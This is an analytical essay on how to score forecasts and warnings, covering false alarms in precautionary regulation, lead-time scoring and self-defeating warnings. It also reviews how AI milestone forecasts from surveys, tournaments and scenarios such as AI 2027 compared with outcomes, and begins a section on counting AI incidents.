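| Net gain if a precaution costs 1 and saves 20 | 570 | 427.5 |

The sensitive system is better once a precaution saves about 13 times what it costs, so a reviewer who calls either system better overall is making an assumption about the costs of whoever takes the precaution.

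False alarms can also make later warnings less useful. If people have heard so many that only half of them respond to the next warning, it prevents half as much harm, and the minimum probability that justifies issuing it doubles.

### How often are official precautions unnecessary?

If regulators rarely raised false alarms, tolerating them would do little harm. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 review for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how common they are. They collected 88 cases in which somebody had claimed that governments overreacted to a health or environmental risk. They counted a case as a regulatory false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce the risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk didn't exist.

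| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 |
| Alarm without any regulation | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Precaution would create another risk | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were a mass vaccination against swine flu, warning labels for the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner concluded that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

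Their account of the swine flu case shows how a false alarm can follow from a reasonable decision. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at an American army base fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918–1919, and one died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The flu never came back, but the vaccine appeared to cause a rare neurological disease. By mid-December, there were 107 reported cases and six deaths.

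We can apply the cost-loss rule to what Ford knew. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented all of that, spending $135 million was worthwhile at any probability of a pandemic above 3.5%, and if it could have prevented half, above 7%. With the lawsuits that followed, the programme cost more than $220 million, which would raise the thresholds to about 6% and 12%. Several theories at the time suggested that a pandemic was due, so a probability above 12% wouldn't have seemed unreasonable.

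But the rule compares only two choices, and Ford had more. One member of the vaccine advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Officials thought distributing it at that point would take too long. Storing it would have cost almost as much at first, but nobody would have suffered side effects from a vaccine they didn't need.

#### Criticism of the review

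In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected to the classification, which Hansen and colleagues had first published that year. Cox argued that they had labelled highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, or ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Under such criteria, some of the 28 "real" risks could be false alarms.

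The definition also sets a much higher standard for a false alarm than for an undecided case, because proving that something is harmless is very hard. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans".

The Scientific Alliance, a critic of precautionary regulation, complained in an article on Cambridge Network's website that a scare doesn't count under this definition unless regulators acted on it. That requirement makes sense for a study of regulation but not for judging people who issue warnings. For example, the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism is among the 11 alarms that regulators didn't act on. Large studies found no link, and ten of the original paper's authors withdrew their support for its findings, so a record of warnings would have to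 include it as a false alarm.

The share of false alarms therefore depends heavily on the definition. It is 5% if we divide the four false alarms by all 88 cases, and 13% if we count only the four false alarms and the 28 real risks. It would be 53% if every uncertain case and every unregulated alarm turned out to be false.

But none of these figures is a false-alarm rate, because most of the cases came from a handful of works whose authors had picked them as examples of overreaction. Nobody listed all the warnings that regulators received over the same years, so we don't know what share the 88 represent or whether they are typical. The editors of an earlier volume in the series had asked industry representatives for examples and received no suitable ones, but that doesn't establish how common false alarms were either.

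Hansen and Tickner nevertheless say that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with warnings that governments wrongly ignored. The ignored warnings came mainly from the agency's case studies, which its editors chose because harm had followed. The forecaster's dilemma applies here again, because comparing a set of ignored warnings that came true with a set of heeded warnings that did not can't show how often a new warning will be right.

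### Can a score pay for lead time?

A warning is only useful if it leaves enough time to act, and some scoring schemes put a value on that time. Entrants in the 2019 PhysioNet challenge, a medical computing competition, had to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive-care patients. Each hour, an entrant's program either raised an alarm for a patient or stayed silent, and the organisers awarded points according to how close the patient was to developing sepsis.

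| Time of the decision | Points for an alarm | Points for silence | Probability above which an alarm pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day before sepsis | −0.05 | 0 | Never |
| 9 hours before | 0.50 | 0 | 9.1% |
| 6 hours before | 1.00 | 0 | 4.8% |
| At onset | 0.33 | −1.33 | 2.9% |
| 3 hours after | 0 | −2.00 | 2.4% |
| Patient never gets sepsis | −0.05 | 0 | Never |

The last column applies the cost-loss rule to a patient who will either develop sepsis at that time or not at all. Six hours before onset, for example, a correct alarm gains 1 point and a false one loses 0.05, so the threshold is 0.05 ÷ 1.05. The reward peaks at six hours and falls to zero at twelve, so an earlier alarm doesn't always score higher. An alarm a day ahead is scored as a false one, even if the patient later develops sepsis.

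EMBERS was a system that predicted civil unrest in Latin America from news, social media and other public data. Its evaluators scored it on several measures instead of a single total. They matched its warnings one-to-one with protests that newspapers later reported. Precision was the share of warnings that matched a protest, and recall was the share of protests that matched a warning. Lead time was the number of days from a matched warning to the news report.

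Reporting precision, recall and lead time separately leaves users to decide how to trade them off. Suppose there are ten protests. One system issues ten warnings two days ahead and eight match, so its precision and recall are both 80%. Another issues 40 warnings ten days ahead and eight match, so its recall is also 80% but its precision is only 20%. A shopkeeper who needs an hour to put up shutters would prefer the two-day warnings, but an embassy that needs a week to move its staff could use only the ten-day warnings.

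#### Do these scores reward honesty?

Under the PhysioNet points, an entrant does best by raising an alarm whenever the expected gain is positive, so they have no reason to raise one against their own judgement. But the points don't reveal the entrant's exact probability. If the points implied a threshold of 5%, and an organiser asked for probabilities and raised the alarm at that threshold, someone who believed 10% would do equally well by reporting 10% or 90%. The score would therefore be proper but not strictly proper. If the organiser instead set the alarm at 50%, the score would no longer be proper, because the same forecaster would gain by exaggerating.

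None of the three EMBERS measures is a safe target on its own. A system can raise its precision by issuing only its surest warning, and its recall by warning of a protest everywhere every day. It can raise its average lead time by adding wild guesses far in advance, because only the guesses that succeed enter the average.

Adding a lead-time bonus to an ordinary accuracy score is also risky. If early forecasts count for more only when the event happens, forecasters gain by exaggerating, as they do under time averages whose weights depend on the outcome. The organiser has to base the extra weight on the scheduled deadline, not on the time left before the event.

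A proper score can still give special attention to costly misses. To see how, imagine many users who each stand to lose 1, with thresholds c spread evenly between 0 and 1. They all act if the forecast p is above their threshold. If the event happens, users with thresholds above p have failed to act, and each loses 1 − c more than necessary. If it doesn't happen, users with thresholds below p have each wasted c. The total losses are

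(1 − p)² ÷ 2 if the event happens,

p² ÷ 2 if it doesn't,

which is half the Brier score. So the Brier score assumes that users with every threshold matter equally. An organiser concerned with rare disasters could instead count only the users with thresholds below 10%. If the event happens, a forecast of 2% then costs about four times as much as a forecast of 8%, whereas the ordinary Brier score puts them only 13% apart. Honest reporting is still the best policy, because every user included in the total does best with the true probability.

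### Warnings that prevent the event

All these scores assume that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, but a good warning is often meant to change it. In the late 1970s, Americans debated whether to ban nitrites, which preserve bacon and other meats but can form cancer-causing chemicals called nitrosamines in the body. Regulators instead limited nitrites in bacon, required an additive that blocks the reaction, and monitored producers. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of nitrosamines. Two critics later listed nitrites among the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times", but Hansen and Tickner thought the episode looked more like smart management of a risk.

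Sometimes no single probability can be right. Suppose an attack has a 60% chance of happening if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it acts, and the government acts whenever the public forecast is at least 25%. A forecast of 60% triggers action, which lowers the true chance to 10%, while a forecast of 10% leaves the true chance at 60%. A forecaster who wants the best Brier score should say exactly 25%, which is just enough to trigger action. The expected score is then 0.11, compared with 0.34 for saying 60%, even though the chance of an attack isn't 25% whether or not the government acts.

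The forecaster could instead give two conditional forecasts, 60% if the government doesn't act and 10% if it does. These describe the situation correctly and show the government what acting would achieve. But the organiser can score only the forecast whose condition comes true. If the government acts, the 60% forecast can't be scored, so a forecaster who wanted to force a response could have said 95% without penalty.

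Scoring many such forecasts doesn't fully solve the problem, because governments tend to act where the danger is greatest. Suppose 100 cities each face a possible attack. In half of them, acting cuts the chance of an attack from 60% to 30%. In the other half, it cuts the chance from 10% to 5%.

| | Cities that act | Expected attacks there | Cities that don't act | Expected attacks there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
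| High danger | 45 | 13.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Low danger | 5 | 0.25 | 45 | 4.5 |
| All cities | 50 | 13.75 (27.5%) | 50 | 7.5 (15%) |

Precautions halve the risk in every city. Someone who doesn't know which cities are in high danger should still forecast a 27.5% risk if a city takes precautions and 15% if it doesn't. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated and would earn good scores, but anyone who took them as advice would conclude that precautions nearly double the risk.

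Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, makes the same point about elections. A forecast that the economy will do badly if the Democrats win may be accurate only because voters turn to them when the economy is already doing badly. Prediction markets can't settle whether the Democrats caused the trouble, because the markets can pay out only on observed events.

One remedy is to add more conditions. If the forecasts for the 100 cities also specified the level of danger, they would be 60% and 30% for high-danger cities and would show the true effect. Ten such yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for human forecasters but not for AI systems. Alexander reports that at least one company is trying something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. Adding conditions fails if an important one is missing from the list.

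The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on causal questions in Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what would have happened otherwise. About a year earlier, the institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. It can use the game to test whether they have improved, but the real world is harder to forecast than Freeciv.

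Choosing by lottery which cities act would also reveal the effect, since danger would then be equally common in both groups. Few governments would agree to that when lives are at stake, so a reviewer usually has to look for other evidence of what would have happened without the warning. In the swine flu case, only 40 million of about 200 million Americans had the vaccine, and the virus didn't reappear anywhere in the world that winter, so the vaccination programme can't be the reason it stayed away. With nitrites, chemists could check that the nitrosamines existed and that the new rules removed them, although nobody knows how many cancers this prevented. Many warnings about AI concern disasters without precedent, and there may be neither kind of evidence for them. The reviewer then has little to go on except the forecaster's reasoning and record on other events.

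## What do reviews of past AI milestone forecasts show?

Most AI forecasts on record are about milestones, such as test scores, company revenues and tasks that no machine could do before. Most people who have checked recent forecasts against events conclude that AI advanced faster than forecasters expected. Some reviewers also rank the forecasters, often without allowing for the dates of their predictions.

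### Predictions up to 2016

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts gave much the same dates as other people. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so the only forecasts that could be scored were those whose dates had already passed, and all of them were wrong. Scoring only these would show that people had expected AI too soon, even if the forecasts for later dates were good.

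AI Impacts made scoring easier in 2016 by asking machine-learning researchers about 32 narrower tasks, such as transcribing speech and folding laundry. The researchers estimated how many years it would be until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, 352 researchers replied, and their forecasts were "just right" overall.

Levermore (2023) reached a similar conclusion after scoring the forecasts in February 2023, six and a half years after they were made. A task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of trying, so Levermore scored the researchers' forecasts for the first five and a half years and allowed one more year for results to appear. The researchers had expected about nine of the 32 milestones to happen in that period, and ten did. Levermore also multiplied all their waiting times by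 the same factor to test whether earlier or later forecasts would have been more accurate.

| Change to every waiting time | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| No change | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |

A newsletter copy of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* lists a score of 0.19 for the unchanged forecasts, which still rank first.

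The researchers' score of 0.21 is no better than they would have got by giving every milestone a 31% chance, the share that happened (10 of 32). They were right about how many milestones would happen but not very good at predicting which ones. They did have some ability to tell them apart, since shuffling their forecasts at random would give a worse score, about 0.27 on average. Six of the ten milestones that happened, including writing good Python code, count as 10% forecasts under Levermore's method, which rounds anything between 10% and 50% down to 10%. Levermore thought this rounding had worsened the researchers' score, but drawing straight lines between their stated points gives almost the same result, about 0.22.

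The verdicts are also open to dispute. Levermore judged that AI could not yet get high marks for a high-school essay, but according to Asterisk, AI started writing such essays in 2022. Changing that verdict would raise the score from 0.21 to 0.24, as much as making every forecast 1.2 times faster.

The wording of the question also affects the score. The researchers' median estimate was that AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song in ten years. But when asked for the chance of such a song within ten years, they gave 27.5%. If no AI had written one by the deadline, they would score 0.25 on the first wording and 0.08 on the second.

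### Benchmarks outran the forecasts

From 2021 to 2023 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of scores on AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the actual score fell in "the far right tail" of their forecast distributions. By the second year machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

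Forecasts on a wider set of questions erred in both directions. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the site's combined forecasts when each question closed, for the 69 questions with clear answers by June 2023. Metaculus had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors offset each other, leaving no overall bias. The average log score was 0.70, better than the score of 0 for spreading probability evenly over the allowed range, but worse than Metaculus's average of 2.17 on all its numerical questions.

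Prieto found no sign that accuracy depended on the time between a question's closing and its resolution. This is weak evidence that the gap doesn't matter, because the study mainly compared horizons of under a year with horizons of about two years, on different questions. The 95% interval for the effect was −0.002 to 0.002 per unit of time. If the unit is a day, the score could change by as much as 0.73 a year, more than the average score.

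The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a cleaner comparison between groups, because its 169 participants all forecast between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so the scored forecasts covered about three years at most. On the four AI questions, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts had assigned 24.6%.

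Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants did not beat a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Still, when someone claims credit for foreseeing AI progress, their forecast should be compared with a trend line drawn on the day they made it.

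The institute also hoped to learn whose views on long-term dangers to trust, but it found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. The AI part of such a test is also small. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that only nine AI experts answered the tournament's question about when advanced AI would arrive.

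### Seven weeks that changed a one-year forecast

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The survey attracted 421 respondents, mostly through social media and a newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI, a research institute, compared the respondents' median forecasts with the actual outcomes.

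| | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
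| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The apparently near-perfect FrontierMath forecast combines predictions made before and after a large jump in the best score. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. During that time, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that o3's score was already higher than the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who responded before the announcement. Their median was therefore at least 16 points below the actual end-of-2025 result.

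If more people had answered in early December, the overall median would have been lower and the survey would have looked like another underestimate, even if everyone's judgement had been just as good. A fair ranking would rank people who answered before the announcement separately from those who answered after it.

Respondents also started from outdated figures. AI Digest told them that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45%. The revenue baseline relied on OpenAI's sales in August 2024, but the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have given $21.8 billion from the correct baseline, so the outdated one explains about 40% of the error.

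A mistaken starting point may have pushed the software forecasts the other way. According to AI Digest, o3 scored 71.7% on SWE-bench when allowed five attempts at each problem, whereas the survey counted only the first. Anyone who took 71.7% as the current record was likely to predict too high a score.

### Predictions without probabilities

Many well-known predictions give no probabilities, so their reviewers have had to find other ways to grade them. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence in 2027. The group grades the scenario by how fast real progress has been in comparison. A pace of 1 means that reality is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. For a quantity that grows steadily, we can calculate the pace as

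pace = time to reach today's level in the scenario ÷ time to reach it in reality.

For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading company's value reached $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, which is roughly one third of the scenario's pace.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimates that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The best SWE-bench score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, well below the forecast of 85%.

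The overall figure depends on how the grader combines the predictions. Averages over categories, such as revenue and computing power, gave 58% to 66%. Averages over the 15 individual predictions gave 75% or 84%, because seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The AI Futures Project prefers the lower figures because it thinks computing power is a weaker indicator of how capable AI has become.

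In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the grade to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise may come from its dropping old predictions, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025. If it had kept the same predictions, going from 65% after nine months to 75% after 16 would have required a pace of about 88% over the seven months in between.

The same set of predictions can get a different grade depending on when it is graded. Suppose every milestone in a scenario arrives exactly four months late. After eight months, only the first four months of the scenario have happened, so the pace is 50%. The pace rises to 75% after 16 months and 90% after 40 months, although the forecaster's error is still four months. A reviewer who also reported the delay in months would not mistake the rising pace for an improvement in the forecast.

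These differences affect the group's own forecasts, which it adjusts using the grade. AI would be able to replace a company's human programmers by mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

The grade also applies to a single path that the scenario's writers found plausible, not to their overall forecasts, which had later median dates. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, had a median of 2030 for a superhuman programmer, which the scenario placed in March 2027. If AI keeps progressing at 75% of the scenario's pace, a superhuman programmer will arrive after the scenario's date but before Lifland's median.

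#### One-year predictions

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes all its predictions for the next twelve months, so they have the same horizon. A year later, it grades them as hits, partial hits or misses. By its own count, 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 produced 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half.

The yearly rates ranged from 44% to 75%. Each year had at most ten predictions, so the standard error is around 16 points and the differences could easily be luck. By topic, the writers did best on what companies would do with AI (75%) and worst on investment and geopolitics (38% each). Without a benchmark from the time of each prediction, we can't tell whether the overall rate of 48% is good.

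Some of the misses were predictions made too early. In 2018 the writers predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The writers think a one-year deadline should penalise such predictions. The deadline does measure whether they got the timing right, but a chip buyer who read the prediction in 2018 would have had more warning than one who read a correct prediction in 2021.

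A smaller collection shows that bold predictions of fast progress often fail. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from AI Forecast Ledger, tracks 11 prominent forecasts. Five had been settled by September 2026, and only the forecast of an olympiad gold medal had come true. The failed forecasts included Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

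### The LEAP panel and mathematics

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd writes about AI and has been a member of the LEAP panel since August 2025. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

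Todd predicted faster progress than most of the panel did, but still underestimated AI on several benchmarks. Todd expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. The panel's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

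Much shorter-term forecasts also soon looked too slow. The panel forecast AI's "time horizon", which the evaluation group METR defines as the length of software task, in hours of expert work, that AI can complete with an 80% success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

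Mathematics produced the largest errors. In the 2016 survey, the median researcher gave AI a 10% chance of proving theorems good enough for top journals within ten years, and a 50% chance within 50 years. AI Impacts later added a question about solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium problem. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that the median answer in 2023 was 27 years, or about 2050. In December 2024 more than 1,000 researchers gave a median of about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, about 28 years before the 2054 median.

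We can't tell from a median so far out what chance the researchers gave to a solution in 2026. To compare them with later forecasters, we can assume that each forecaster thought the yearly chance was constant, and again set aside the Clay institute's rules. Alexander reports the most recent forecast, from summer 2026, in which top human and AI forecasters put the chance of a solution that year at 5%.

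| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Implied chance per year | Log score of the stated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | December 2024 | 50% by 2054 | 2% | −0.69 |
| Median LEAP expert | August–September 2025 | 20.4% by 2030 | 4% | −1.59 |
| Top forecasters | Summer 2026 | 5% by the end of 2026 | About 10% | −3.00 |

The ordinary score ranks these forecasts in exactly the wrong order because each group answered a question with a different deadline. The researchers come first only because their deadline was 30 years away, while the people who thought a solution most likely in any given year come last. As a result, the early forecasts look better than the late ones here. Assuming a constant rate is crude, since many people expected AI to speed up, but it makes the three forecasts roughly comparable.

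It also shows that forecasters were learning, but too slowly. Giving a 5% chance weeks or months before the proof was a much bigger failure of foresight than giving the same chance in 2022 would have been. This is only one event, though, and Alexander notes that some experts don't think AI forecasting has a special problem.

Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit for this forecast, but because of the forecaster's dilemma, we can't judge his skill without his other predictions from that time.

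### Which rankings survive matching by date?

Only some of these comparisons involve people who answered the same questions at about the same time.

| Comparison | Same questions? | Same dates? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts and superforecasters, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Experts gave higher probabilities to all four AI results |
| People with short and long AI timelines, 2025 survey | Yes | Within seven weeks | No significant difference |
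| LEAP experts and superforecasters, 2025–2026 | Yes | Yes | The gap varies by question and has sometimes reversed |
| Company heads and everyone else | No | No | No fair ranking possible |

The experts' 2022 lead over superforecasters still holds, but it may not describe the two groups today. In 2025 they gave almost identical forecasts for AI progress on a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. By spring 2026 the superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than the experts. Their median date for an AI with a time horizon of eight hours was 2028, while the experts' was 2030. They also put artificial general intelligence, if it arrives this century, in 2047, and the experts put it in 2050.

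The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists in 2025 and again nine months later to rate how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale of the impact of technologies. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points and the experts' by 0.20. A reviewer who compared experts' 2025 forecasts with superforecasters' 2026 forecasts would credit the superforecasters with insight that came partly from nine extra months of news.

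Group medians also don't show the individual forecasters a reviewer most wants to find. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between individuals. Superforecasters also disagreed with one another to some extent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a quarter of them expected AI to score at least 60% on the hardest LiveCodeBench Pro problems by 2030, although the group's median forecast was low.

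The good forecasting reputation of company heads is harder to test. Todd suggests that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. That is 33% to 100% of the predicted pace, a range that also includes every grade given to *AI 2027*. Few company heads attach probabilities to their predictions, and different people remember different predictions. Company heads also know about their companies' unreleased models. One who predicts a public result in June may have seen a private version of it in April, so comparing their predictions with public forecasts from the same day would overstate their foresight.

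Matching forecasts by date also matters when judging whether a forecaster has improved. Todd says that he had corrected two mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate. He had expected progress halfway between an old, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and he had treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as much smaller than one from 10% to 20%, although both are doublings. The corrections are sensible, but his later forecasts also had shorter horizons and another year of evidence for the faster trend, which could explain the improvement. To tell whether the corrections helped, a reviewer would have to compare his lead over the rest of the panel at each date.

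### Skill or one shared bet?

A forecaster can build a good record on many AI questions just by being right that AI in general will advance faster than others think. The four AI results from the 2022 tournament fit this explanation well. Suppose we multiply the superforecasters' odds for each result by 3.4.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Superforecasters' odds × 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 26% |
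| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% | 21% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 46% |
| Olympiad gold medal | 2.3% | 8.6% | 7% |

A single multiplier reproduces every expert forecast to within five percentage points. The experts' entire advantage could therefore come from greater confidence in AI rather than a better sense of which results were most likely. All four results happened, so the questions can't show whether the experts would have recognised a milestone that was further away.

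The same confidence would have made earlier forecasts less accurate. If the researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected everything 1.5 times sooner, their Brier score in early 2023 would have worsened from 0.21 to 0.29. The tournament's climate experts were also more hopeful than the superforecasters about technology in their own field, and they were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable power to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Perhaps experts tend to be optimistic about their own subject, and AI has progressed fast enough since 2022 to make optimistic forecasts more accurate.

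Correctly predicting a general speed-up can take skill. Someone who studied the growth of computing power in 2022 and concluded that benchmark scores would soon jump had a better reason for confidence than someone who just likes new technology. But both would score the same on the four questions, so a reviewer would need their written reasoning, or their forecasts on other subjects, to tell them apart.

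Correctly predicting where AI would advance quickly and where it would advance slowly would be better evidence of skill, but few forecasters have done this so far. Metaculus forecasters predicted too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected about half the revenue that AI companies earned and about three times the public concern that arose. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but Epoch AI found that they were no more accurate overall than the others, and if anything slightly less accurate.

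*AI 2027* did well on revenue but expected company valuations, SWE-bench scores and AI's speedup of AI research to rise faster than they did. Its largest error, according to the AI Futures Project, was in forecasting how much attention the public would give AI. Todd's benchmark forecasts were high, but he gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. His $225 billion forecast for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. He correctly expected no large effects on jobs or economic output so far, but so did most other forecasters.

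A reviewer could test for this kind of skill by speeding up everyone else's forecasts by a common factor, as Levermore did with the 2016 survey, and choosing the factor that gives the best score. A forecaster who only expected faster AI progress in general would do no better than this adjusted crowd. One who beat it on several unrelated AI subjects would have shown some ability to predict which would advance faster. The test is demanding because the reviewer chooses the factor with hindsight. It also requires milestones that didn't happen as well as ones that did.

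The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030 and will provide another small test. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%. Multiplying the superforecasters' odds by 3.4 gives 3%, so the experts were much more optimistic than usual on this question.

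## How have forecasts and warnings of AI incidents fared?

Benchmark scores are usually public, dated and hard to dispute, but AI incidents, in which an AI system causes harm, are often none of these. Few people have made numerical forecasts of incidents, and few of those forecasts have resolved, so most of the evidence comes from substitutes such as companies' risk ratings and laboratory trials.

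### What counts as an incident?

The AI Incident Database, a public collection with human editors, lists cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. It has 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to find incidents in the news. The monitor's total for January 2026 alone was 435.

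The two collections also define incidents differently. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event that causes actual harm and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm. A driverless car that narrowly misses a pedestrian could therefore be an incident in the first collection but only a hazard in the OECD's.

Both sets of totals can change later. The AI Incident Database keeps adding cases to past years, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) says events are usually reported days to months after they happen. The OECD monitor gathers articles about an event for four days, and later articles are likely to become separate entries. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that newspapers often return to a story months or years afterwards, so one incident can become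 several entries. The OECD also replaced its method of sorting stories in November 2024 and began relabelling the older ones. Its methodology page gives the daily number of incidents and hazards as around 10 in one place and 30 in another.

Even a perfect count of incidents wouldn't show whether AI had become more dangerous. The AI Incident Database's total rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025, but if people used AI twice as much in 2025, the number of incidents per use fell by 22%. The public-health paper proposes dividing by a measure of exposure, such as the miles that driverless cars cover in California. For deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes of real people), it uses the popularity of the main open-source programs on GitHub, a website for sharing code. This measure is much weaker because one popular program can produce any number of fakes.

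### Forecasts of incident counts

Epidemiologists, aviation analysts and shipping researchers already forecast incidents, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) made one of the few attempts for AI in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*. They extended the OECD's monthly incident totals, which had risen from about 20 in 2018 to a peak of 844 in early 2024. For 2030, their worst case was more than 2,500 incidents a month, their average case was around 1,000, and their best case, which assumed strong regulation, was below the level at the time of the forecast.

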